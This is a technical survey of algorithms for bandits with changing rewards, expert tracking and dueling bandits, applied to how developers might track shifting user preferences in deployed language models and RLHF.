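
The argument uses different cases for short and long windows. In the short-window case, rewards stay fixed and the best arm has only a small lead, of order √(K log w / w). The learner keeps discarding the evidence for this lead, so it must play inferior arms in a constant fraction of rounds to recover it. The resulting loss is about T√(K log w / w), which shrinks as the window grows. In the long-window case, a single change can keep the learner on a poor arm until the old observations leave the window, causing a loss proportional to w. The best window length balances these two losses, giving a loss of about T^(2/3).

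Other algorithms, such as EXP3.S, a variant of Exp3 for changing rewards, achieve a rate of about √T when there is at most one change. Garivier and Moulines obtained the same rate for sliding windows only because they held the gap between the arms fixed as T grew. Mendelson and Tadmor instead choose a gap to suit each window. Developers won't know the gaps in advance, so no choice of window can guarantee them the √T rate.

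This theorem gives little reason to reject a sliding window at realistic horizons. For two arms and a million rounds, the proven lower bound on the window's worst-case loss is about 1,500, while the published guarantee for EXP3.S allows a loss of about 15,400. The window's worst case is certain to be worse than that of EXP3.S only beyond a trillion rounds, where the lower bound exceeds the EXP3.S guarantee.

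### Learning without knowing the drift

All of these methods need an estimate of how much will change. Two well-known algorithms are designed to work without one by detecting changes themselves.

Auer, Gajane and Ortner published AdSwitch in 2019. It drops an arm once the arm is clearly worse than another, then retests it at random times in case it has improved. As in the method of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, checks for small improvements are longer and rarer. Ignoring constants, an improvement of 0.5 takes four trials to detect and one of 0.05 takes 400. When AdSwitch detects a change, it discards its data and starts again. Its regret is of order √(KLT), up to logarithmic factors, and it does not need L as an input.

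MASTER (Wei and Luo, 2021) is more general because it can add change detection to any algorithm for fixed rewards that satisfies certain conditions, including algorithms for problems with far more structure than a choice among a few arms. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, describe how it works.

MASTER runs many copies of the base algorithm on different timescales. It divides a block of 2ⁿ rounds into intervals of length 1, then does the same for lengths 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the whole block. In each interval it starts a fresh copy with a probability that is lower for shorter intervals. For example, a block of about a million rounds (2²⁰) contains 1,024 intervals of 1,024 rounds. If the base algorithm's average loss shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds, each of these intervals gets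 a copy with probability 1/32, so about 32 copies start. When copies overlap, the one with the shortest interval makes the choices and the others pause. Short copies start without old data, so they can detect that a neglected arm has improved.

Each copy also produces an optimistic estimate of the best reward available. MASTER restarts if a copy finishes with clearly more reward than the lowest of these estimates in the block, which suggests that some arm has improved. It also restarts if rewards since the start of the block are clearly below the estimates, which suggests that good arms have got worse.

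Wei and Luo claimed that MASTER, without knowing L or V, keeps regret within logarithmic factors of the smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T. No method can do better, even if it knows L and V. But Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* that a recently discovered error invalidates the published proof.

The thresholds for restarting are a separate problem. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither test statistic can exceed 1. The threshold for detecting an improvement is at least

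54 (log₂T + 1) log T / √T,

which for a million rounds is 15.6. The threshold for detecting a deterioration is a third of that, or 5.2. Neither test can ever fire at this horizon, however drastically preferences change. In their 2024 paper, Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that both tests can work only if T is at least 1.24 billion. With the settings that Wei and Luo propose for ordinary bandits, the minimum for two arms is 143 billion. An assistant that received a million judgements a day would need almost 400 years to collect them.

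MASTER's regret bound has a similar defect. Regret over T rounds can't exceed T, but the bound is larger than T for every horizon up to 4 × 10¹⁴. For a million rounds, it is about 1.4 billion. Even if someone repaired the proof, the bound would give a developer no useful assurance.

Gerogiannis and colleagues confirmed the problem in simulations with five arms, up to 100,000 rounds and 4,000 runs per setting. MASTER detected no changes in any of them. Its regret was close to that of an algorithm that restarted with a probability of 5% in every round.

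Methods that used a standard statistical test for changes did much better. In one setting, the rewards changed ten times, by 0.1 to 0.4, and such a method flagged 8.3 changes on average. When each new best arm led by only 0.005 to 0.05, it flagged 1.2 on average. Missing changes this small matters less, because staying with the old arm loses little reward. Surprisingly, two versions that were not designed to retry neglected arms performed better than the one that was.

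### Testing for a change directly

MASTER looks for rewards that break its theoretical regret bounds, which are loose. A more direct approach is to test whether an arm's average reward has changed. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *DAL* (Detection Augmented Learning), a general method first released in 2025. DAL combines an algorithm for fixed rewards with a change detector and a schedule for trying a selected set of arms. When the detector finds a change, DAL resets the algorithm and clears the detector's records.

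One of their detectors is the generalised likelihood ratio test. For n observations from one arm, it considers every way of splitting them into k earlier and n − k later ones, and computes

k × kl(earlier mean, overall mean) + (n − k) × kl(later mean, overall mean).

For approvals, kl(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y)), which measures how far a rate of x is from a rate of y. The sum is large when two separate means fit the data much better than one. The test flags a change if the sum reaches log(n^(3/2)/δ) for at least one split. The experiments use δ = 1/√T.

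Suppose 80% of the first 100 users approve of warm answers, and approval then drops to 20%. With T set at a million, the test needs about 22 more judgements to detect the drop, if the observed proportions match the true rates. If approval instead falls from 80% to 75%, the test needs about 4,100 more judgements, even with 10,000 earlier ones to compare against. A change of a few percentage points could easily go unnoticed in one user's feedback, but a developer pooling many users' feedback might detect it within a day.

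Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that DAL achieves regret of order √(LT) in several types of bandit problem, ignoring factors that depend on the number or complexity of the options. The proof requires changes to be large enough to detect and at least roughly √T rounds apart, multiplied by logarithmic factors. DAL doesn't need to know when changes will happen or how many there will be.

The experiments did not impose this condition. Gerogiannis and colleagues tested nine kinds of bandit problem over 50,000 rounds and averaged the results of 15 runs. The problems had either steady drift or about 9, 76 or 660 abrupt changes. They report that DAL consistently had lower regret than its competitors, including some that were given the amount of change in the rewards in advance. Its advantage was largest when changes were rare.

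They then compared DAL with WeightUCB, a discounting method, on rewards that drift at random. They gave WeightUCB the true amount of variation in each run. At the slowest drift tested, it still had 7.3 times DAL's regret in one type of problem and 3.4 times in another. With faster drift, WeightUCB overtook DAL in two of the three types and came within 3–4% of it in the third. A plausible explanation, which Gerogiannis and colleagues also give, is that slow drift is hard to distinguish from noise over short periods. A method that assumes fixed rewards loses little until the changes have accumulated, when a restart corrects it. When drift is fast, the learner's estimates are out of date before the detector has enough evidence.

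DAL's scheduled trials probably contributed little to these results. According to the published formula, a learner that monitors ten arms repeats its first set of trials only after about 166,000 rounds, more than three times the length of the experiment. DAL also tries all the monitored arms after each restart, and the intervals between trials get shorter as restarts accumulate. Between scheduled trials, the detector relies on the base algorithm's own choices, which the experimental version also monitored when the set of arms was finite. This can work well when all arms depend on a shared set of parameters, because a change in the parameters shows up in the arms already in use. It would not have revealed the new taste for clarifying questions in the earlier example.

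DAL also did best on nine real-world datasets, including news clicks, advertising, share prices and clinical trials. The news data come closest to showing changing tastes, but the way they were prepared may have favoured DAL. Gerogiannis and colleagues averaged the click rates within half-day periods, smoothed out small deviations and removed articles that stayed the most popular for too long. This turns gradual trends into sudden steps, which are easiest for a change detector to find.

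### Information that soon expires

Discounted UCB explores more when its memory is short, as the shares of 11% and 0.5% illustrate. By contrast, Liu, Van Roy and Xu (2023) argue in *Nonstationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* that a learner should sometimes explore less when what it learns will soon be out of date, because it has little time to benefit from that information.

Suppose an assistant gives warm answers and estimates a 20% chance that users now prefer blunt ones. The style they prefer gets 0.6 more approvals per answer on average. Ten blunt answers would be enough to tell which style that is, at an expected loss of 3.6 approvals. If users do prefer blunt answers, the assistant can switch and gain 0.6 approvals in every later round until tastes change again, so the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 per round. The test is therefore worthwhile only if current tastes last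 for more than 30 rounds after it ends.

Liu, Van Roy and Xu developed predictive sampling to take this into account. It builds on Thompson sampling, a common method in which the learner draws a plausible current mean for each arm from its beliefs and picks the arm with the highest one. Thompson sampling tends to try uncertain arms, even when what the learner finds out will be useless in the next round. In predictive sampling, the learner instead draws a plausible sequence of future rewards and picks the arm that would look best now to someone who knew that sequence. If an arm's mean changes completely in every round, future rewards contain no information about its current mean, so the learner has no reason to explore that arm. If the mean is stable, future rewards contain a lot of information about it, and the method behaves much like Thompson sampling.

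For an assistant, this would mean exploring lasting preferences, such as how much detail a user likes, and mostly not exploring passing moods. This again requires a probabilistic model of change. A developer might be able to estimate one for tastes that come and go often, but could hardly do so for a moral view that shifts once in a generation.

### What the methods would mean for a deployed model

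A developer could apply the same ideas to the data and checkpoints of a language model. The following table gives the closest equivalents.

| Method | Equivalent for a deployed model | What the developer would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Give older comparisons less weight in training | How often preferences will change |
| Sliding window | Drop comparisons beyond a certain age | How often preferences will change, and by how much |
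| Scheduled restart | Retrain from an earlier checkpoint at fixed intervals | The total variation V |
| Change detection | Retrain from an earlier checkpoint after an alarm | Which answers to monitor, and how small a change matters |
| Predictive sampling | Collect feedback mainly on preferences that will last | How each preference is likely to evolve |

Reweighting is the easiest method to add to existing training, including DPO, because it only changes how much each comparison counts. But it can leave very little data. With a hundred changes in a million rounds, the recommended discount factor is 0.9975, and the weights add up to no more than 400 comparisons. That may be enough to choose between two styles, but it is about 1% of the number of prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model. A model that has to learn about many kinds of answer needs a longer memory, so it will adapt more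 slowly.

Dropping old labels has the same drawback, and it also removes the only evidence on subjects that rarely come up. If users ask about funerals once in every 10,000 conversations, a window of 7,400 rounds will often contain no feedback on the subject. A bandit algorithm would then try every option again. A language model would fall back on what it had learned from other subjects or from earlier training, possibly without anyone noticing.

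A developer who restarts preference training has to choose a checkpoint to start from. When Rexp3 restarts, it discards everything it has learned and gives all arms equal weight. No checkpoint of a language model is neutral in this way. One saved after the first round of preference training still reflects the old preferences. Retraining from an earlier one can remove the influence of old labels, but the model will still have learned from text written years ago, which reflects the values of that time. Retraining also discards preferences that haven't changed, such as a preference for correct answers, unless the developer adds back the data that taught them.

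Change detection avoids needless retraining, but it doesn't show why approval has changed. The cause might be a shift in taste, new instructions to annotators or an influx of users from another country. The cause is irrelevant to a bandit learner, since the rewards have changed either way. But a developer who retrained the model after an influx of new users could end up serving them at the expense of existing users whose preferences hadn't changed.

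## Tracking regret when every option can be scored

A bandit learner has to keep retrying options it has given up, because it sees feedback only on the one it chooses. In prediction with expert advice, the learner sees after each round how every option would have done. György, Linder and Lugosi (2011), in *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts*, call this the full information case. Theorists call the options experts, but an expert can be a rule as simple as "always answer warmly". Losses replace rewards in this literature. If both lie between 0 and 1, a loss is one minus the reward.

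Full feedback removes the need to explore, but a learner can still be slow to adapt. The standard method, exponential weights, works like Exp3 without the guaranteed exploration or the adjustment for untried arms. After each round, it multiplies the weight of each of the K experts by exp(−η × loss), where the learning rate η controls how much one round's loss changes the weights.

Suppose the assistant could see how each user would have reacted to both a warm and a blunt answer. Warmth has an average loss of 0.2 and bluntness 0.8 for 500 rounds, and then the two are reversed for another 500. With the learning rate usually recommended for this horizon, about 0.074, the blunt style's weight falls to about one five-billionth of the warm style's by the halfway point and takes the remaining 500 rounds to catch up. In the second half, the assistant gets about 290 fewer approvals than it would have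 by always answering bluntly, even though the feedback favours bluntness throughout that half.

### Fixed Share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solved this problem with a method called Fixed Share, which adds one step to exponential weights. In the version that Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012) analyse in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, the learner updates the weights twice after each round:

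1. It multiplies each weight by exp(−η × loss) and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. It replaces each weight v with (1 − α)v + α/K, where α is a small number.

The second step takes the same small fraction from every weight and divides the total equally among them, so no weight can fall below α/K. A low minimum is enough, because the weight of an expert that starts doing well grows exponentially. In the example, suitable values are about 0.001 for α and 0.27 for η. The blunt style's weight then settles at about 0.3% in the first half and overtakes the warm style's a little over 30 rounds after the change. The delay reduces approvals by about 19 instead of 290.

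### Counting the sequences

Tracking regret compares the learner with the best sequence of experts that switches at most S times. We can bound it by treating each such sequence as a single expert and applying the ordinary bound for exponential weights.

That bound follows from the total weight before rescaling. With N experts, the total starts at 1, and in each round its logarithm falls by at least η × (the learner's expected loss) − η²/8. At the end, the total is at least as large as the best expert's own weight, which is exp(−η × its total loss)/N. Combining the two gives

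regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8,

and the best choice of η turns the right-hand side into √(½ T ln N). For ten fixed experts and 10,000 rounds, this is about 107.

Specifying a sequence with exactly S switches means choosing S of the T − 1 possible switching times, a first expert, and one of the K − 1 other experts at each switch. With ten experts, 10,000 rounds and at most five switches, there are about 4.9 × 10²³ sequences. The natural logarithm of that number is 54.6, so the regret is at most √(5,000 × 54.6), or about 522. This bound is about five times the bound for a single fixed expert, but about 5% of the largest possible loss.

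No computer could store a weight for each sequence, but Fixed Share gets almost the same result with ten weights. As György, Linder and Lugosi explain in *Tracking the best of many experts*, Vovk showed that it is equivalent to running exponential weights over all the sequences with particular starting weights. A sequence with S switches starts with a weight of at least

(1/K) × (α/K)^S × (1 − α)^(T − 1 − S).

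With α = S/(T − 1), the logarithm of the inverse is at most 56.8, slightly more than the 54.6 above, and the bound on expected regret rises to about 533. György and colleagues also give a bound that holds with a chosen probability. For a probability of 95%, this bound is higher by about 122.

Most of the extra regret comes from not knowing when the switches happen. A learner that knew the five times could restart exponential weights at each one, and its bound would be about 263, compared with 533 for Fixed Share tuned for five switches. Not knowing how many switches to expect matters less. If developers tune Fixed Share for one switch or 25 when there are five, the bound rises to about 700.

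When every option can be scored, going from ten experts to 1,000 raises the counting bound only from 522 to 643. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) reports that adapting Fixed Share to bandit feedback multiplies the quantity under the square root by the number of arms. Other things equal, this makes the bound about three times as large for ten arms and 32 times as large for 1,000 arms, where it exceeds the number of rounds.

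Regret can be much lower still if the experts predict probabilities, the learner may average their predictions, and the loss is the squared error. Exponential weights then has a regret of at most 2 ln N. In the example, this bound is about 109 with five switches and less than 5 for a single fixed expert. The bound for five switches rises only to about 155 if the horizon grows from 10,000 rounds to a million.

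These bounds hold for any sequence of losses, so they do not require preferences to change slowly or at random. They do not account for how people would have reacted to a different course of action, which is the subject of policy regret.

### Settings on a continuous scale

The warmth of an answer could also be a setting between 0 and 1. In *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, Zinkevich (2003) studied a learner that sees the loss for every possible setting after each round. His method, online gradient descent, moves the setting a small step in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. The benchmark can be any sequence of settings, and its path length P is the sum of the distances between consecutive settings.

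Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, state Zinkevich's bound for a constant step size η as

7D²/(4η) + DP/η + ηTG²/2,

where D is the width of the range and G is the steepest slope of any cost curve. With a step size proportional to 1/√T, regret is of order √T × (1 + P). Suppose that D and G are both 1, there are 10,000 rounds and the step size is 0.01. If the benchmark moves by 0.6 five times, P is 3 and the bound is 525. If it moves ten times as far, the bound is 3,225.

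A larger step would follow the second benchmark better. With the best step size for P = 30, the bound falls to about 800. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee regret below the order of √(T(1 + P)). Their method, Ader, matches this rate without knowing P. It runs several copies of gradient descent with different step sizes and combines their outputs as if they were expert advice. Its bound in this example is about 1,330.

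The benchmark should follow users' general taste rather than the best setting for each round taken separately. If a different user gives feedback in each round, the best setting varies with individual tastes, and a learner that tracked it would be fitting noise. A benchmark based on general taste changes much less between rounds.

*An Equivalence Between Static and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2024) proves that the ideal regret bound based on the sum of squared steps, or squared path length, is impossible in general. Such a bound would be useful when taste moves in many small steps, because a thousand steps of 0.001 have a path length of 1 but a squared path length of only 0.001. Even with full feedback, then, gradual drift is not as harmless as the squared path length suggests.

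### Doing well in every period

A tracking bound of 533 over 10,000 rounds allows most of the loss to fall within a single stretch of, say, 600 rounds. Users during that stretch could get poor answers almost every time while the long-run average looked good. Adaptive regret reveals this because it is the largest static regret over any unbroken interval.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that Fixed Share also controls adaptive regret. When α and η are tuned for intervals of up to τ rounds, the regret on each interval is at most √(½ τ ln(eKτ)). With ten experts, this bound is about 71 when τ is 1,000 and 20 when τ is 100, so the regret it allows per round is larger when τ is smaller.

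Daniely and colleagues went further and obtained a guarantee for intervals of every length at once. Like MASTER, their method runs copies of an ordinary algorithm on many timescales, but with full feedback all the copies can learn from every round instead of taking turns. The method gives more weight to copies that have done well, and by round 10,000 it is running 14 of them. It can be run without knowing S, because low regret on each of the S + 1 stretches between switches adds up to low tracking regret. However, the constants in the published bound are so large that the bound exceeds the length of every interval within roughly the first 250,000 rounds.

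Daniely and colleagues prove that no comparable guarantee is possible with bandit feedback. A learner with low overall regret retries rejected answers so rarely that it can completely miss a brief improvement in one of them.

Full feedback also makes it easier to manage without an estimate of the number of switches, S. Suk and Kpotufe cite a proof by Marinov and Zimmert that, if the timing of changes can depend on what the learner does, no bandit algorithm can achieve the best tracking rate for every S without knowing S.

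### Where feedback from people fits

User approval is bandit feedback because each user reacts to only one answer. A reward model appears to supply the missing feedback because it can score any answer, including those nobody was shown. Developers could use it to assign a loss to each of ten styles in every round and run Fixed Share on those losses.

The bound of 533 would then apply to the losses that the reward model predicts. Suppose each prediction is within 0.05 of the true loss. In each round, the learner's true loss may be 0.05 higher than predicted and the benchmark's 0.05 lower. Over 10,000 rounds, this could add 1,000 to the regret, almost twice the original bound.

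The errors also grow as the labels age. In the example of warm and blunt answers, a reward model fitted to the first 500 rounds would keep giving warmth a loss of 0.2 and bluntness 0.8 after users had changed their minds. Fixed Share would return a little weight to bluntness every round, but the outdated scores would remove it again, so the assistant would never switch.

New labels correct this only for the kinds of answer that people judge. If developers collect comparisons between answers that the current assistant tends to give, the reward model still scores the kinds that the assistant no longer gives, but it has to extrapolate those scores without current evidence. For example, it would keep giving clarifying questions a low score if nobody had judged one for years.

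A fixed panel that regularly re-scores a standard set of answers comes closer to full feedback. Each answer gets a new score, whether or not the assistant still uses it. But scoring K answers takes K judgements, so a given number of judgements pays for only T/K rounds. Putting T/K in place of T in the bound for exponential weights gives an average loss per round of

√(K ln N / (2T)),

which contains the same factor of √K as the bandit bounds. A panel thus has no obvious advantage in how much it learns per judgement. Its advantages are that panellists see the inferior answers instead of users who need help, and that no answer in the set goes unchecked. The results still reflect only the panel's preferences, and only for the standard prompts.

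Scoring one extra answer per round may be enough for some purposes. In *Adaptive Regret for Bandits Made Possible* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the learner plays one arm and observes the loss of a second without incurring it, but must choose both before seeing any feedback. The algorithm achieves regret of order √(Kτ log K) × (log T)^1.5 on every interval of length τ, which Daniely and colleagues proved impossible when the learner observes only one arm. A developer could imitate this by giving the user one answer and sending another to a rater, provided the rater's score is a good measure of what the user would have thought of it.

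Developers could also get full feedback from a single comparison if each expert were instead a value profile, a fixed account of what people want that gives a probability that an annotator will prefer answer A to answer B. Once the annotator has chosen, the developers can score every profile on that choice. If the annotator picks the warm answer, a profile that gave this an 80% chance has a squared error of 0.04, and one that gave it a 20% chance has a squared error of 0.64. With η = 1/2, the first profile keeps 98% of its weight and the second keeps 73%. After 20 such choices in a row, the first outweighs the second by about 400 to 1 if no weight is redistributed.

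This gives full feedback about predictions but not about answers. The choice of pairs still matters, because the labels cannot distinguish two profiles that agree on every pair annotators see, however much they disagree about other answers.

### Keeping unlikely profiles

The redistribution step in Fixed Share suggests that developers should keep some weight on value profiles that currently look wrong. A profile whose weight has reached zero can never recover, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. Preventing this adds little to the loss. In the example with ten experts and five switches, α is about 0.0005, so the minimum weight is one in 20,000. Redistribution moves at most 0.05% of the total weight per round, which adds at most five to the loss over 10,000 rounds.

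A learner that chose profiles at random would occasionally act on unlikely ones, which may be unacceptable if one of them would approve of dangerous answers. With full feedback, developers can keep testing such a profile against new labels without letting it influence the assistant, whereas a bandit learner would have to act on the profile to evaluate it. The developers would lose the guarantee for periods when the excluded profile was best, but they would still see that its predictions had improved.

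Equal redistribution may also be wasteful if old preferences tend to return. Suppose there are 1,000 profiles and 50 switches in 10,000 rounds, but only three profiles are ever the best. Counting all sequences with up to 50 switches gives a regret bound of about 1,820, while counting only those that use three profiles gives about 1,350. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) presents efficient methods that use this repetition by returning some weight to profiles that did well in the past, with less for the more distant past. Under mild conditions, their bounds are better than Fixed Share's but not quite as good as the bound from counting only sequences that reuse a few profiles. Favouring old value profiles would speed up a return to an earlier view and could slow the adoption of a new one.

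Redistribution can help only if the right profile is already in the set. Suppose every profile in the set loses 0.4 per round and a missing one would lose 0.1. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner could have zero tracking regret while people lost 3,000 more than they would have with the missing profile.

*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) eases this restriction by allowing new experts to join at any time. If developers add one profile in round 5,000 and measure squared error, the learner's extra loss relative to that profile over the next 5,000 rounds is at most about 22. The guarantee doesn't cover losses from before the profile enters, and someone still has to think of the profile. A high prediction error might suggest that a profile is missing, but it could also mean that people disagree. If annotators are evenly and unpredictably split between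 two answers, even the best possible forecast has an average squared error of 0.25.

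## Tracking preferences from comparisons alone

The dueling bandit problem models learning from comparisons, the kind of feedback that RLHF relies on. In each round, the learner shows the user two arms and observes only which one the user preferred.

A preference matrix lists the probability P(a, b) that arm a beats arm b for every pair of arms. The gap between a and b is P(a, b) − 1/2, so an answer that wins 80% of its comparisons with another has a gap of 0.3. An arm shown against itself wins half the time.

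The usual benchmark is the Condorcet winner, an arm that no other arm beats. Dynamic regret in each round is the average gap between the current Condorcet winner and the two arms shown. If the warm answer beats the blunt one 80% of the time, which is 0.3 above even odds, showing the two together adds 0.15 to regret and showing two blunt answers adds 0.3. The learner avoids regret only by showing two warm answers, but then it learns nothing about the blunt style. Checking whether a rejected style has improved therefore adds regret here too.

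### Rates with and without advance knowledge

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, run two copies of Exp3 against each other. One copy picks the first arm and the other the second. Each copy earns a reward of 1 when its arm wins, so both learn to pick arms that are hard to beat. After each round, the algorithm adds a small share of the total weight to every arm, much as Fixed Share does.

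If the learner knows L, the number of changes in the preference matrix, its regret is of order √(LKT), up to logarithmic factors. If it knows the variation V, which is the largest change in any matrix entry between consecutive rounds, summed over all rounds, its regret is of order (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3). Saha and Gupta prove matching lower bounds. Ordinary bandits have the same rates, so learning only which arm won does not by itself make change harder to track. But if the learner doesn't know L in advance, their guarantee worsens to L√(KT), which is five times as large when there are 25 changes.

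Kleine Buening and Saha's *ANACONDA* (2022) removed the need for this knowledge. Its algorithm compares randomly chosen pairs of arms and drops an arm once another has clearly beaten it. Like AdSwitch, it retests dropped arms at random times, and it restarts once it has dropped every arm. Its regret is of order K√(ST), up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of times the Condorcet winner changes.

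As with ordinary bandits, S can be much smaller than L, for example when only the preference between two losing styles keeps changing. But the new guarantee has a factor of K instead of √K, which makes the bound about three times as large for ten arms.

### A safe answer that comparisons can't reveal

For ordinary bandits, Suk and Kpotufe obtained a better guarantee by counting only significant shifts, which leave no arm safe to keep playing. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) shows that no algorithm can achieve such a guarantee for dueling bandits in general. Even with three arms, a Condorcet winner in every round and no significant shifts, every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least T/8 over T rounds, a quarter of the maximum possible.

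The proof uses two preference matrices, and a coin toss before each round decides which one applies. If the three arms are styles of answer, the probabilities are as follows.

| Outcome | First matrix | Second matrix | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm beats neutral | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 − ε | 1/2 |
| Neutral beats blunt | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 − ε | 1/2 |
| Warm beats blunt | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Here ε is smaller than 1/√T. Warm is the Condorcet winner under the first matrix, and blunt is under the second. Neutral never wins overall, but it is never more than ε behind. A learner that always showed two neutral answers would lose less than 1,000 over a million rounds.

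The learner cannot discover this. It doesn't know how the coin landed, so whichever pair it shows, each arm is equally likely to win. Those odds are the same whether the safe arm is warm, neutral or blunt.

The T/8 bound comes from counting the 2T places that the learner fills, two in each round. Warm and blunt are each the worst arm, with a gap of 1/2, in about half the rounds. Each round's regret averages over two places, so every place given to warm or blunt adds 1/8 to the regret on average. A learner with regret below T/8 must therefore give these two arms fewer than T places and neutral more than T. If neutral and blunt swap roles, the learner still sees coin flips and behaves as before. It then gives more than T places to an arm that now adds 1/8 each time on average, so its regret exceeds T/8. Applying the same argument to all three possible safe arms raises the bound to about T/6,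 which is also the regret from choosing at random.

This could not happen if users rated each answer separately. Suppose approval for warm and blunt answers switched at random between 80% and 20%, while approval for neutral ones stayed at 78%. Warm and blunt answers would each average 50%, well below neutral ones. An arm that is always close to the best has a high average reward but may not have a high average win rate.

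The theorem is consistent with the earlier guarantees. The winner changes in about half of all rounds, so V, L and S grow in proportion to T, and none of those guarantees implies a small average loss. The result matters because an algorithm for ordinary bandits would find the safe arm regardless of these changes.

### Two conditions that restore the guarantee

Suk and Agarwal identify two conditions that together make tracking significant shifts possible. Both require a ranking of the arms in each round, though the ranking may change from one round to the next. Take any three arms with i ranked above j and j above k:

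- strong stochastic transitivity: gap(i, k) is at least as large as both gap(i, j) and gap(j, k);
- stochastic triangle inequality: gap(i, k) is at most gap(i, j) + gap(j, k).

(The printed version of the second condition contains a typing error. Its last term repeats the gap between i and k, where it should have the gap between j and k.)

Neither condition is enough on its own. The construction above satisfies the first but not the second, because the gap between warm and blunt is 1/2 while the two intermediate gaps add up to only 2ε. Suk and Agarwal also give a construction that satisfies the second but not the first. Two arms take turns being the one that always beats the other, and both beat a third arm by only ε. The third arm is the safe one, even though it looks slightly worse in every comparison.

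When both hold, the gap between the best arm and any arm c is at most twice the gap between the best arm and b, plus the gap between b and c. If b is safe, comparisons with b are enough to show that c is bad, so the learner doesn't need to know which arm is currently best.

Suk and Agarwal's algorithm, METASWIFT, keeps one candidate arm in every comparison and draws its opponent at random from the arms still in contention. It drops an arm that has clearly lost to the candidates over some stretch of rounds, and replaces the candidate when another arm has clearly done better than the whole recent sequence of candidates. Like ANACONDA, it also retries dropped arms at random times and restarts when none are left. It doesn't learn a full ranking, which could change in every round without affecting what the learner should do.

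The algorithm's regret is at most a constant times log³T × √(K(shifts + 1)T), where K is the number of arms, T is the number of rounds, and "shifts" is the number of significant shifts. The algorithm doesn't need to know the number of shifts. Because of the log³T factor, the bound for three arms and no shifts only falls below the largest possible regret at about a billion rounds, even if the constant is 1.

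The algorithm does much better in simulations. Suk and Agarwal used ten arms and 50,000 rounds, with preferences that satisfied both conditions, and averaged the results of 50 runs.

| Algorithm | Regret, no changes | Regret, four changes |
|---|---|---|
| METASWIFT | 3,048 | 3,346 |
| ANACONDA | 4,863 | 5,331 |
| Interleaved filtering, designed for fixed preferences | 140 | 14,142 |
| Random pairs | 18,688 | 18,684 |

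Four changes multiplied the regret of interleaved filtering by about 100 and barely affected METASWIFT's. But when nothing changed, METASWIFT's regret was about 20 times that of interleaved filtering, so a developer who expects stable preferences would have to accept much higher regret to get this protection.

### What the Bradley-Terry model assumes

The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both conditions. Under it, the gap between two answers is

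g(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) − 1/2,

where x is the difference between their scores. Suppose i leads j by x points and j leads k by y points, so that i leads k by x + y. Since g rises with the difference, g(x + y) is at least as large as both g(x) and g(y), which is strong stochastic transitivity. For positive differences the curve also gets flatter as it rises, and it starts from g(0) = 0. Two separate steps from zero therefore add at least as much as one combined step, so g(x + y) is at most g(x) + g(y), which is the triangle inequality. With leads of one point each, the separate gaps are 0.23 and 0.23, and the combined gap is 0.38.

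Kleine Buening and Saha remark that models with scores and any increasing, symmetric curve satisfy both conditions. This claim is too broad, because the triangle inequality also requires the curve to have a suitable shape, such as the flattening of the Bradley-Terry curve. As a counterexample, suppose the warm, neutral and blunt answers score 2, 1 and 0, and users barely notice a difference of one point but always notice a difference of two. Their preferences then match the first matrix in the T/8 construction exactly.

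A developer who relies on METASWIFT's guarantee therefore assumes both that people have consistent rankings and that the strength of their preferences follows a certain pattern. Whether it does is an empirical question.

### Evidence from human votes

The largest body of evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. They found that votes between closely related models are more one-sided than their Bradley-Terry scores imply. For two versions of the same model, the votes were as one-sided as Bradley-Terry would predict if the score difference were 37% larger. The difference would have to be 26% larger to match the votes between different sizes of one generation, and 12% larger for other models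 from the same lab.

One explanation is that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ, whereas choosing between very different answers is more a matter of taste. The pattern was similar but weaker in a smaller set of votes from 2025.

Differences of this size are enough to break both conditions. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. According to the scores, the 70B version would beat an unrelated model ranked just below the 8B version only slightly more than 60% of the time. That is less often than it beats the stronger 8B version, which violates strong stochastic transitivity. An unrelated model halfway between the two would violate the triangle inequality, because the gaps on either side of it would be about 0.05 each, while the direct gap between the two Llama models is 0.147.

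Outright cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, seem to matter less. Bakshi and colleagues report that models that allow for cycles predict new votes almost no better than models that don't. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) does find frequent violations of transitivity in win rates, including in Arena votes on tasks with images, where Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. But chance can easily create a cycle in the observed win rates of closely matched models, and would do so a quarter of the time for three equally good ones. Gharat and colleagues also found a Condorcet winner in every dataset they tested, so it may be safer to assume that this benchmark exists than to assume the transitivity conditions hold.

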